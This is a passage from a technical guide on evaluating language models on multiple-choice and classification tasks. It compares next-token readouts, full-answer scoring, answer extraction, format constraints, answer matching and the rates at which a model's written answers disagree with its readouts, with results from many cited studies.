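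They first compared three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% by letter and 65% by answer text. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 26% by letter, which is about chance, and 32% by text, so it had a little knowledge that scoring by letter missed. It also failed an artificial multiple-choice task that required no knowledge, which suggests that it struggled with the format.

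In the large Chinchilla model, 45 components, 32 of them attention heads, accounted for 80% of the positive contributions to the correct letter's logit. "Content gatherer" heads carry information from the text of the correct option to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads then use it to find the matching letter and raise its logit. Two steps are needed partly because the model processes text from left to right and each letter comes before its option, so nothing at the letter's position can depend on the option's text. When the researchers replaced A to D with random capitals, this account explained only part of the model's behaviour. When they used the digits 1 to 4, the model did poorly on the questions.

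Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, extended the work to three openly available models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They ran a model on two versions of a question with the correct option in different positions, copied the internal values of one layer from the first run into the second, and checked whether the answer changed. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, the information that determined the answer appeared at layer 24, mostly through a single attention head, and later layers raised the logit of the chosen letter.

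When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle layers favoured A, B, C and D, although these were not in the prompt. The model switched to the listed letters only at layer 29. Qwen showed a similar switch. These findings come from questions the models answered correctly, but they give a reason to label options A, B, C and D rather than use unusual symbols.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also built a test that isolates binding. The prompt says that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours. All their models could write the colour with 100% accuracy, so any error in the lettered version came from the format. Olmo's base model went from near chance to near 100% on this test between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while it was still poor on harder questions. An evaluator can use a similar test to check whether a model's wrong labels come from difficulty with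 the task or only with the letters.

More recent papers add detail about tuned models. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes the model as first selecting the content of its answer and then binding it to a symbol, although the experiments used one prompt layout and two simple datasets. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) identified attention heads that, much like Chinchilla's content gatherers, attend mainly to the options' text when the model selects an answer.

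### When letters overtake full answers

As models improve, letters usually become the better choice for knowledge questions. Gu and colleagues scored OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU during training, using both letters and full answers. At first, full-answer scoring gave a useful signal while letter scores were at chance. After about 400 billion training tokens, the model began to handle letters, and its letter score then rose well above its full-answer score, which levelled off.

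Finished models showed the same pattern. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest of the 15 base models scored close to chance with letters but above it with full answers. The strongest, Llama3-70B, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with full answers.

Gu and colleagues recommend running both methods and reporting the higher score, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) does for its base models. This makes weak and strong models easier to compare, although the higher of two uncertain scores tends to be slightly too high. Finding the higher score also requires known answers, so this approach cannot show which method to use on unlabelled data.

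The better method depends on the task as well as the model. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models on eight benchmarks without solved examples. On MMLU, letters averaged 63.6% and full answers 40.1%, but on HellaSwag letters averaged 34.4% and full answers 70.8%. Full answers also scored higher on two other tests that ask for a natural continuation. Adding up to ten solved examples narrowed the gaps but often did not close them. The study used only the length-normalised score, so it may exaggerate the advantage of letters on tests where PMI works better, such as OpenBookQA.

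Lee and colleagues then trained a small classifier to choose a format for each question. When people used rules to decide which format suited a question, the resulting choices lowered accuracy on most tasks, including by 17 points on OpenBookQA. Choices learned from the models' results raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points on the three continuation tests. But the classifier's input included the position of the correct answer, which an evaluator labelling new texts doesn't have, so the improvement may be unattainable in practice.

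### Three MMLU scores for the same model

In 2023, users of a public ranking of open models noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU there than in its own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the discrepancy to three programs that all claimed to run the same test:

- The original MMLU code compared the probabilities of the four letters.
- HELM, Stanford University's evaluation software, counted an answer as right only if the model generated the correct letter, so any more probable token outside the four made it wrong.
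- The Evaluation Harness from the research group EleutherAI, which the ranking used, listed the options but scored each letter together with its text, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

| Model | Original: letters | HELM: generated letter | Harness: letter and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
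| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B lost about 15 points and fell behind Falcon 40B when the scored string included the answer text. GPT-NeoX gained 7 points, which fits the finding that weak models do better on full answers. The Harness also left out the line naming the subject, so the scored string was not the only difference. HELM's scoring rule is stricter than the original one, so with identical prompts it could never give a higher score. Falcon's 57.1% on HELM is higher than its score under the original rule, so it must reflect some other difference, such as the word "Question:" that HELM placed before each question.

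The Harness developers changed their code to match the original, and Hugging Face began recomputing the ranking. The old and new numbers were both called MMLU scores, although they measured different things.

### Five methods on the same items

Most comparisons cover only two or three ways of obtaining a label. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, compared five on questions about what a speaker means, in seven categories such as irony, humour and metaphor. Each category had 20 to 40 items with two, four or five options, and people had already answered them in an earlier experiment. The methods were:

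- free generation, in which the model wrote up to 50 tokens and the researchers judged by hand whether the reply matched the intended meaning;
- string scoring, which is full-answer scoring, with several normalisations;
- label scoring, which is the next-token readout, with letters or numbers;
- rating aggregation, in which the model rated each option on a five-point scale and the score was the average rating, weighted by probability;
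- embedding similarity, which represents the prompt and each option as lists of numbers and picks the option closest to the prompt.

In rating aggregation, an option would score 4.5 if ratings 4 and 5 each had a probability of 0.5. The method needs a separate rating for every option.

The four models were GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, text-davinci-002, LLaMA-2 7B and FLAN-T5-XL. Label scoring was the most accurate method for all but GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, though the best method for text-davinci-002 varied by category. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, free generation was slightly better and gave the highest accuracy of any combination of model and method, and even string scoring beat label scoring. Ratings used more resources without improving accuracy, and embedding similarity generally did worse. The choice of method seemed to matter most for the weaker models.

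Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that researchers who choose among these methods after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the conclusion they want, and suggest registering the analysis in advance. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of its models used in the study, so the ranking of methods is mainly of historical interest.

### Label words in text classification

The advantage of letters on knowledge tests does not carry over reliably to text classification. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested eleven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on five datasets with between 3 and 151 labels. Replacing the labels with single-token identifiers lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average. A plausible reason is that a label word describes the content of the text, whereas the model has to match an identifier to its label, which becomes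 harder as the list grows.

Cook and Song speed up the scoring of label words by arranging the labels in a prefix tree, in which labels that begin with the same tokens share a branch, and scoring only the positions where branches divide. If the airport task had "partly refuses" as a fifth class, the first decision would be between "complies", "partly", "refuses" and "unclear", and a second would be needed only after "partly". If "unclear" consisted of several tokens, the later ones would be skipped, because no other label begins the same way. On the three largest label sets, the method removed 88% to 96% of the steps and performed about as well as scoring the labels in full.

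Even a single-token label can have a meaning that affects accuracy. *SALSA* (2025) varied the label tokens for RTE, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Without fine-tuning, accuracy varied substantially with the choice of tokens and fell when their usual meaning clashed with the class, as "N" would if it stood for "follows". After fine-tuning, the differences nearly disappeared.

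The label format can still matter after fine-tuning, though. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, on a dataset with one label per text, the Mistral model that wrote out its labels reached an F1 of 0.753 with letters, 0.785 with full names and 0.850 with a JSON list. Each figure again comes from a single run, so the small gain from letters to names is uncertain.

*Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) points out that benchmarks usually use the label names chosen by a dataset's creators, while companies often supply department names, abbreviations or internal codes. Training a small classification model on varied label wordings helped with unfamiliar words but not with abbreviations or codes. An accuracy measured with "billing complaint" as the label may therefore not hold when the same class is called "BC-04".

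## Letting the model write, then extracting the label

Some services return no probabilities, and some models write out their reasoning before they answer. In both cases the evaluator must find the label in the written reply. The result then depends on how long the reply may be, how a program searches it, and how the evaluator counts replies with no usable label.

### Giving the reply room to finish

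The evaluator sets a maximum number of new tokens for each reply. A few tokens are enough for a bare letter, but the same limit cuts off a reply that explains itself first. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only this limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems:

| Limit in tokens | Replies that hit the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
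| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

A generous token limit adds little to the average reply's length. When Verma raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the average reply grew only from 290 tokens to 293, because most replies ended on their own, and accuracy did not improve. Reasoning models need a much higher limit. With Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode switched on and a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning used all the tokens and accuracy was 8.4%.

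Evaluators usually choose greedy decoding to reduce variation between runs, but it doesn't make replies fully repeatable. Verma found that switching the routine that computes attention within the same software changed the replies to 39 to 55% of prompts. Many such changes don't change the label.

### Patterns and the replies they misread

The cheapest extractor is a regular expression, a short formula for a piece of text to search for. In this notation, `[A-D]` stands for any one of the four letters, `^` for the start of the reply, and `\b` for the edge of a word. Each of these patterns looks reasonable for the airport item, and each fails on a reply whose intended label is B:

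| Pattern | Reply | Label returned |
|---|---|---|
| `Answer: [A-D]` | `Answer: **B**` | none, because of the asterisks for bold type |
| `^[A-D]` | "Although it warns the user, the chatbot then helps. B." | A, from "Although" |
| `answer is [A-D]`, first match | "At first sight the answer is C, but the chatbot does suggest ways to pass the time. I choose B." | C |
| `\b[A-D]\b`, last match | "B. The chatbot gives too much help for C." | C |
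| `complies` | "The chatbot partly complies." | A |

Only the failure in the top row is visible, because the program returns nothing and the evaluator can count the misses. The other four produce wrong labels that look the same as correct ones. Loosening a pattern therefore tends to replace misses with wrong labels that go unnoticed.

The choice of extraction rule can have a large effect on a score. Verma applied three rules to the same GSM8K replies. Taking the last number in the reply gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is", gave 54.59% because it often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation.

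In other cases the strict pattern does worst. In *Say What You Mean*, a November 2024 article from the software company .txt, Kurt rescored recorded replies from Llama 3 8B to a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names. A strict pattern gave a score of 0.35 because it missed replies such as "The answer is AAA R." A language model used as the extractor gave 0.57, and a few broader patterns gave 0.61. Kurt wrote the broader patterns after seeing what the strict one missed, so they may do worse on new replies. Neither study shows that one rule is best in general, so the practical approach is to compare the extractor's labels with a person's on a sample of replies from each model.

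### Counting replies without a label

Most evaluations use a chain of fallback rules, for example reading a field from a JSON reply and, if that fails, searching the text for a letter. Some replies still yield nothing. The model may have refused, run out of tokens, named two options or chosen one that was not on the list. Suppose that there are $N$ items with $K$ options each, that $c$ replies have the right label and that $u$ have no usable label. Three common rules give three accuracies:

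$$\text{misses as errors: } \frac{c}{N} \qquad \text{misses dropped: } \frac{c}{N-u} \qquad \text{misses as guesses: } \frac{c + u/K}{N}$$

With invented results for two models on 1,000 four-option questions, the choice of rule decides which model is ahead:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 600 | 650 |
| Wrong label | 200 | 330 |
| No usable label | 200 | 20 |
| Accuracy with misses as errors | 60.0% | 65.0% |
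| Accuracy with misses dropped | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| Accuracy with misses as guesses | 65.0% | 65.5% |

Counting misses as errors makes sense if a deployed program would use the same extractor, because it couldn't use those replies either. But it understates how often model X picks the right label if the 200 replies contain correct answers in an unexpected form. Dropping the misses assumes that they would have been right as often as the other replies, which is unlikely if the model runs out of tokens mainly on hard questions.

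Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, scored each invalid reply as 0.25, the expected result of a guess among four options. They argued that these replies were probably due to their unusual prompts rather than to the models. They also repeated every experiment with invalid replies marked wrong, which requires no new replies, and reached the same conclusions.

When the labels are the result, misses can distort the class proportions. Suppose that an evaluator wants the refusal rate over 1,000 chatbot replies. The labelling model gives usable labels for 900 of them and marks 90 as refusals. It declines to label the other 100 because they touch on sensitive subjects, and 50 of those replies are also refusals. The true rate is 14%, but dropping the misses gives 10%, and counting them all as "unclear" gives 9%. The evaluator should keep misses in a separate category,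 so that "unclear" describes the chatbot's reply and not a failure of the labelling.

### How well extraction agrees with human readers

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared automatic labels with the answers that people found in the same replies. They ran eight tuned models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on a corrected subset of MMLU with 5,700 questions. Each model answered under four prompts:

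- The free prompt asked for the correct answer and said nothing about its form.
- The reasoning prompt asked the model to reason and then finish with "Answer:" and the letter.
- The fixed-format prompt asked for "Answer:" and the letter only.
- The prompt with examples showed five solved questions as earlier turns of the conversation.

Decoding was greedy, with a limit of 512 tokens. Four annotators then read 1,000 replies, 250 from each setting, and recorded the letter each reply gave as its final answer, or "no valid answer". They did not see the correct answers or the models' names.

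The researchers compared three kinds of automatic labelling. The first tried 18 regular expressions in order until one matched. The second was a next-token readout after the prefill "Answer:", which cannot be used when the model writes out its reasoning first. The third was xFinder, a family of language models trained to find the chosen answer in a reply, given the question and options. xFinder-Llama has 8 billion parameters and xFinder-Qwen has 500 million.

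They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, then:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

With four equally common letters, $p_e$ is 0.25, and matching labels on 93% of replies would give a kappa of about 0.907. The results, multiplied by 100, were:

| Method | Free | Reasoning | Fixed format | Examples |
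|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Next-token readout | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder-Llama | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder-Qwen | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Between annotators | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

With a fixed format, patterns did almost as well as a trained extractor. The gap was larger when the models wrote freely, and similarly large when they reasoned. People still agreed with one another on the reasoned replies, so most of these replies had a recognisable answer. The readout's 74.7 measures something different from the extractors' figures, because the readout does not use the written reply. Its low agreement shows that the model often wrote a different answer from the one with the highest next-token probability.

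The annotators found no valid answer in 58 of the 1,000 replies. Half of these came from the reasoning prompt and only five from the fixed format. Contradiction was the most common cause, with 23 cases. Another 15 replies reached the token limit, 12 were irrelevant or named an answer that was not on the list, six were refusals, and two attached the wrong letter to an option's text. Some reasoned replies therefore lacked a valid answer because of the 512-token limit, which an evaluator can raise.

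The choice of extractor can even change whether reasoning appears to help. When answers were extracted with patterns, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 43.1% with the fixed format and 37.7% with reasoning. When they were extracted with xFinder, it scored 43.3% and 43.7%. For Qwen2.5 7B, whose replies were easier to read, reasoning raised the score by three to four points with either method. The study covers only English questions and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and larger current models may follow a requested format more reliably.

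### When the extractor supplies the answer

xFinder's labels mostly differed from the annotators' on replies that people had marked as having no valid answer. In one, the model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then ended with "Answer: B. Africa". In another, it went through four statements about a function and declared each of them correct. xFinder has a "no valid answer" label for such cases but seldom used it.

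To test whether answer extractors detect invalid replies, Molfese and colleagues built a set of 2,000 faulty replies. For half of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed the final answer of a real reply so that it contradicted the reasoning. For the other half, the same model wrote replies that justified several answers. xFinder-Llama classified 1.9% of the contradictory replies and 10.9% of those with several answers as invalid. For xFinder-Qwen, the figures were 0.6% and 0.9%.

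Contradictory replies were about 2% of the annotated sample in ordinary use, so these figures are not error rates for that setting. Recording "Africa" is also defensible, because a user who read only the last line would take that as the answer, and the pattern `Answer: [A-D]` would also return B. The evaluator should decide before labelling whether the stated answer counts or whether a contradiction makes the reply invalid.

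A trained extractor can also answer the question instead of extracting an answer from the reply. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder replies that listed the options and said the correct one was easy to identify, without naming it. On the MMLU questions, xFinder-Llama returned a letter for 58.9% of these replies, and the letter was right 68.2% of the time. On ARC-Challenge, the figures were 67.6% and 82.3%. Chance would give about 25%, so the extractor was using its own knowledge. In a similar test, xFinder-Qwen returned a letter for up to 96.9% of replies but was right on only 23.1% of those, which looks like guessing.

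If the extractor solves the question itself, the tested model gets credit for knowledge it never showed. This error is largest for models that often fail to answer. It could also occur in the airport task if the extractor sees the chatbot's reply and makes its own judgement about the refusal. Giving the extractor only the labelling model's answer and the list of classes mostly prevents this.

### Whether a fixed format harms reasoning

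A fixed format makes extraction reliable, but a model that must begin with "Answer: B" cannot write out its reasoning first. Molfese and colleagues found that removing the format requirement raised average accuracy, as measured by xFinder, by 1.7 points across all MMLU questions and by 2.5 points on science and mathematics questions, but made little difference on humanities questions. A format such as JSON can include a field for reasoning, though researchers disagree about whether such formats still hurt performance.

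*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute. It tested five models, among them GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The models answered in plain language, in a format named in the prompt, in the services' JSON mode, or in plain language that they then converted into the required format. Stricter formats generally lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks. On classification, JSON mode was competitive and sometimes best. It clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose among 49 diagnoses, perhaps because it restricted the model to the permitted answers.

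Extraction failures explain little of the loss in accuracy. Only 0.15% of Llama 3 8B's JSON replies to the last-letter puzzle were unreadable, yet its accuracy was 38 points lower than when it replied in plain language. Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put "answer" before "reason" in every reply to this puzzle, so it gave its answer without reasoning first.

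Kurt objected that the conditions used different prompts. One JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" without describing a tool, a format or the fields to fill in. Kurt rewrote the prompts and reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B, using software that enforces the format. Enforced replies scored 0.78 against 0.77 for unconstrained ones on GSM8K, 0.77 against 0.73 on the last-letter puzzle, and 0.44 against 0.41 on a task about tracking objects. The company .txt makes such software and has an interest in the outcome, and the four-point difference on the puzzle is only six of 150 questions. The rerun is good evidence that the prompts caused this model's large losses, but it only weakly supports the claim that a format improves reasoning.

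Newer experiments measure the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it by masking tokens. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6, although enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%. Three recent commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format.

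Verma found the opposite division on 200 GSM8K questions, with five runs per condition:

| Model | Free reply | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Here, requesting the format did little harm, but enforcing it lowered one model's accuracy by 25 points. In Verma's initial run, Qwen3-8B's free-reply accuracy was only 27.2% because its reasoning mode was on and its replies ran out of tokens. The formats could not be meaningfully compared until the token limit no longer cut replies short.

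Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement, since GSM8K is much easier than competition mathematics. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that a format hurts accuracy when a model is near the limit of its ability. On GSM8K, asking for JSON changed the accuracy of four commercial models by at most four points. On 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, asking for JSON left Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about 89%, but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5 from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o-mini from 62.3% to 34.3%. Haiku scored 80.7% with a prose prompt that asked for the same analysis without JSON, so the length of the instructions accounted for only a small part of its drop.

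"Capacity" does not explain Haiku's drop well, because Haiku did as well as Sonnet without the format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick also found no loss for the same Haiku model on competition mathematics when they asked for JSON. Their format had simple fields for reasoning and answer, whereas Fan's prompt required a long list of fields, and Fan attributes much of Haiku's drop to replies that ran out of tokens. A short format with a high enough token limit might therefore have avoided most of the drop. GPT-4o-mini's loss is harder to dismiss, because it remained when Fan quadrupled the token limit and no reply reached the new limit.

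Both studies recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model answer freely and then put its answer into the required format. For the six open models, this two-step method did significantly better than direct formatting in 42 of 72 comparisons and worse in two. However, the conversion is also done by a model, which can change the answer. On the science questions, five of the six models scored higher after conversion than in their free replies. The conversion may have recovered answers that extraction from the free replies had missed, or the models may have reconsidered their answers.

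The evidence of harm is more mixed for choosing among fixed options. In *The Format Tax*, only 7 of 48 comparisons on the four-option science questions were statistically significant, although a small effect can easily go undetected with 198 questions. On ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, Fan found that JSON slightly helped Sonnet and Haiku but lowered GPT-4o's score by 10.7 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 19.3. A short format with the reasoning field first is a sensible starting point for text classification, and comparing it with free replies on a few hundred items with known labels will show whether it reduces the chosen model's accuracy.

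### Writing the answer without seeing the options

The options in a multiple-choice test can also reveal the answer, and better extraction doesn't fix this. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger gave four open models the options without the question, along with solved examples in the same form. In 11 of 12 model-dataset pairs, the model beat a rule that always picks the most common answer letter, by up to 33 percentage points. Llama 2 70B chose the right ending for 58.5% of HellaSwag items from the options alone, perhaps helped by the style of the machine-written wrong endings.

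The researchers found no sign that memorised test questions explained the models' scores without the question. Judging each option separately did not fully explain the scores either, so the models seem to have compared the options with one another. Sometimes they could work out the missing question. Llama 2 70B wrote its own questions for ARC-Challenge items, and in 43 cases it chose the right answer and wrote a question that could be answered from the options. In 42% of these cases, its question had the same meaning as the original. A high score without the question therefore doesn't prove that a model relies only on superficial cues, or that it uses such shortcuts when it can see the question.

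*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information the options contain by training Qwen3-4B to pick the right one without seeing the question. The model scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%, and 83% on a revised version of TruthfulQA with two options per question. The extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which a language model wrote, made the test harder to guess blindly but easier for a trained classifier to exploit.

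Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching instead. The tested model receives only the question and writes an answer. A second model, the matcher, then receives the question, the answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is easier than judging correctness without a reference.

They tested the idea on difficult mathematics problems, for which a program can check free answers reliably. They measured agreement with that program by Scott's pi, another measure that corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement:

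| Way of grading Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| Matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Matching by Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| True-or-false verdict on each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Full-answer scoring without listed options | 0.07 |

The separate true-or-false verdicts gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but they often marked different questions as correct, so a plausible total can include many wrong grades. Of the disagreements between multiple choice and the program, 85% were questions that the model got right with options and wrong without them. Picking an answer and producing one are different tasks, so the low agreement of 0.26 does not mean that multiple choice was graded badly.

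On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test used in *The Format Tax*, people graded the free answers. Recent matchers agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close. Switching from multiple choice to matching also changed the models' ranking. Several of OpenAI's chat models rose, while some open models that did well on multiple choice fell. Matching cost no more than multiple choice overall, because models wrote longer replies when given options and the matcher's short verdict added little.

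A matcher still adds errors of its own. If a model's true accuracy is $a$, and the matcher rejects a share $m$ of right answers and accepts a share $f$ of wrong ones, the measured accuracy is:

$$a(1 - m) + (1 - a)f$$

For $a$ = 0.60, $m$ = 0.03 and $f$ = 0.05, this gives 0.602, because the errors nearly cancel out. If another equally accurate model writes vague answers and the matcher accepts 20% of its wrong ones, its measured accuracy is 0.662, six points higher. Chandak and colleagues did not test models that try to fool the matcher, and they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores as a safeguard. Rankings stayed stable when they changed the matcher, which is reassuring for ordinary replies but is only weak evidence about deliberate gaming.

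Many questions, such as "Which of the following is true?", also stop making sense without their options. Chandak and colleagues removed questions that were too vague or had several right answers. This eliminated more than half of the items, and the remainder leaned towards science and mathematics. A score on such a subset measures a narrower range of knowledge than the original test.

Answer matching is less useful for text classification. Every item in the airport task has the same four options, so a program given only the options can do no better than always choosing the most common class. Hiding the options would also remove the class definitions from the prompt. If the model described the chatbot's behaviour freely, the program that turned the description into a class would do much of the classification. Matching also needs a reference answer, so it can grade a labelling model on items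 whose labels are known but cannot label new ones.

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, prefer formats in which models construct and explain their answers, because multiple choice tests generation poorly and does not match how people use the models. Where multiple choice is still useful, they argue that test designers can repair it with methods from education. They recommend guidelines for writing questions, scoring rules that discourage guessing, and item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. One common scoring rule of this kind subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer to a four-option question, so blind guessing earns nothing on average. It works only if the model may decline to answer, and the extractor must then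 distinguish a deliberate "I don't know" from a reply it failed to read.

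## How often the two readouts disagree, and why

An evaluator who runs a next-token readout and also lets the model reply has two labels for every item. The mismatch rate is the share of items on which these labels differ. For $N$ items with readout labels $r_i$ and written labels $w_i$, it is:

$$m = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r_i \neq w_i]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. A refusal or a reply that names no option counts as a mismatch with any letter.

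### What the mismatch rate implies about accuracy

Let $m_R$ be the share of items on which only the readout is right, $m_W$ the share on which only the written answer is right, and $m_0$ the share on which both are wrong but differ. Items on which the labels match add the same amount to both accuracies and cancel out of the difference:

$$m = m_R + m_W + m_0 \qquad\qquad \text{acc}_W - \text{acc}_R = m_W - m_R$$

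The accuracy gap therefore cannot exceed the mismatch rate, but it can be much smaller. Suppose both methods score 70% on 1,000 items. If the next-token readout alone is right on 100 items, the written answer alone is right on another 100, and the two give different wrong labels on 50, the mismatch rate is 25% and the accuracy gap is zero. An evaluator who compared only the accuracies would wrongly think the methods were interchangeable.

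The same reasoning applies when there are no right answers to score. The share of items in any one class, such as "refuses", can differ between the two methods by at most $m$.

In the airport example, the next-token readout gave A (complies). Suppose that under greedy decoding the model's written answer begins with "Sure", mentions that the chatbot called the activity unsafe, and ends with C (refuses). The two labels disagree, but if the definitions count partial compliance separately, the correct label is B, so both methods are wrong and the accuracy gap between them does not change. The estimated refusal rate does change, because only the written answer counts the item as a refusal.

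Extraction errors also matter. If the extractor misreads 5% of the replies, the measured mismatch rate can be up to five points too high or too low, so a measured rate of 10% is hard to interpret without knowing the extractor's accuracy.

### Six chat models in early 2024

Wang and colleagues made the first detailed comparison of this kind for chat models. They tested Llama 2 Chat at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The questions came from MMLU and from OpinionQA, which turns Pew Research Center survey questions into prompts. From OpinionQA they kept 414 questions that ask for views on public issues. They presented each question ten times with the options in different orders and averaged the mismatch rate across them. They generated the written answers with greedy decoding.

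On OpinionQA, they varied how tightly the instruction constrained the reply:

- The low-constraint prompt asked the model to select one of the listed options.
- The medium-constraint prompt also asked it to give only a single letter.
- The high-constraint prompt asked it to select an option and start its answer with a single letter.
- The example prompt asked it to select an option and showed the format with placeholder text, ending in "Answer: C".

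To extract the answers to the opinion questions, the researchers labelled 2,070 replies by hand and fine-tuned a Mistral model on four-fifths of them. It labelled 99% of the remaining replies correctly, so extraction errors can explain about one percentage point of the mismatch on these questions. With only 80 training replies, it still reached 96%. String matching labelled 55% correctly, and the same Mistral model without fine-tuning labelled 35%, or 72% with four solved examples in the prompt. For MMLU they used an existing classifier, so the 99% figure does not apply there.

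The MMLU results, with the medium-constraint prompt, were:

| Model | Mismatch rate | Written answer | Next-token readout | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% | 6.1 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% | 7.4 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% | 0.4 |
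| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% | 0.4 |

Mixtral's two accuracies are almost the same, but its labels differ on about one question in eleven. Llama 2 7B's accuracies differ by six points, and its labels differ on more than half of the questions. For Llama 2 7B, $m_W - m_R$ is 6.1 points and $m_W + m_R$ is at most 51.4, so only the written answer was right on between 6.1% and 28.8% of the questions.

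The readout gave the lower accuracy for all six models, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it underestimates accuracy more when the mismatch rate is higher. The 13B model is an exception, because it has a lower mismatch rate than the 7B model but a larger gap. Llama 2 7B refused every question in the MMLU subject on moral scenarios, so its written answers scored zero there. On the other subjects, its written answers must therefore have beaten the readout by more than the overall gap, unless the readout also scored zero on moral scenarios.

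On the opinion questions, the mismatch rate of the Llama 2 models fell from 66.2% at 7 billion parameters to 13.3% at 70 billion. The Mistral models generally had lower rates.

### Openings, refusals and copied letters

The chat models disagreed with their own readouts for several reasons, and each has a different remedy.

An opening phrase such as "Sure" delays the answer, so the evaluator reads the letters too early. A prefill can often help.

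When a model declines to answer in its own words, its reply contains no option letter. Wang and colleagues counted these replies as refusals, along with replies that chose the survey's "Refused" option. Llama 2 7B refused just over half of the opinion questions, while the 70B model refused fewer than 10%. The next-token readout could also return the "Refused" option, but a model that declines in words may not give that option's letter a high probability. Reading the probabilities after the refusal instead would produce an opinion that the model does not express to users.

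The example prompt introduced a different error. With its sample line "Answer: C", the readout for Llama 2 70B was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the high-constraint prompt. The written answers were spread more evenly. Changing the sample to "Answer: A/B/C" shifted both the readout and the written answers towards A and B. In five of the six models, the example prompt produced more mismatches than the high-constraint prompt. For Llama 2 70B, refusals explained few of these mismatches, which fits with the readout copying the letter from the sample line.

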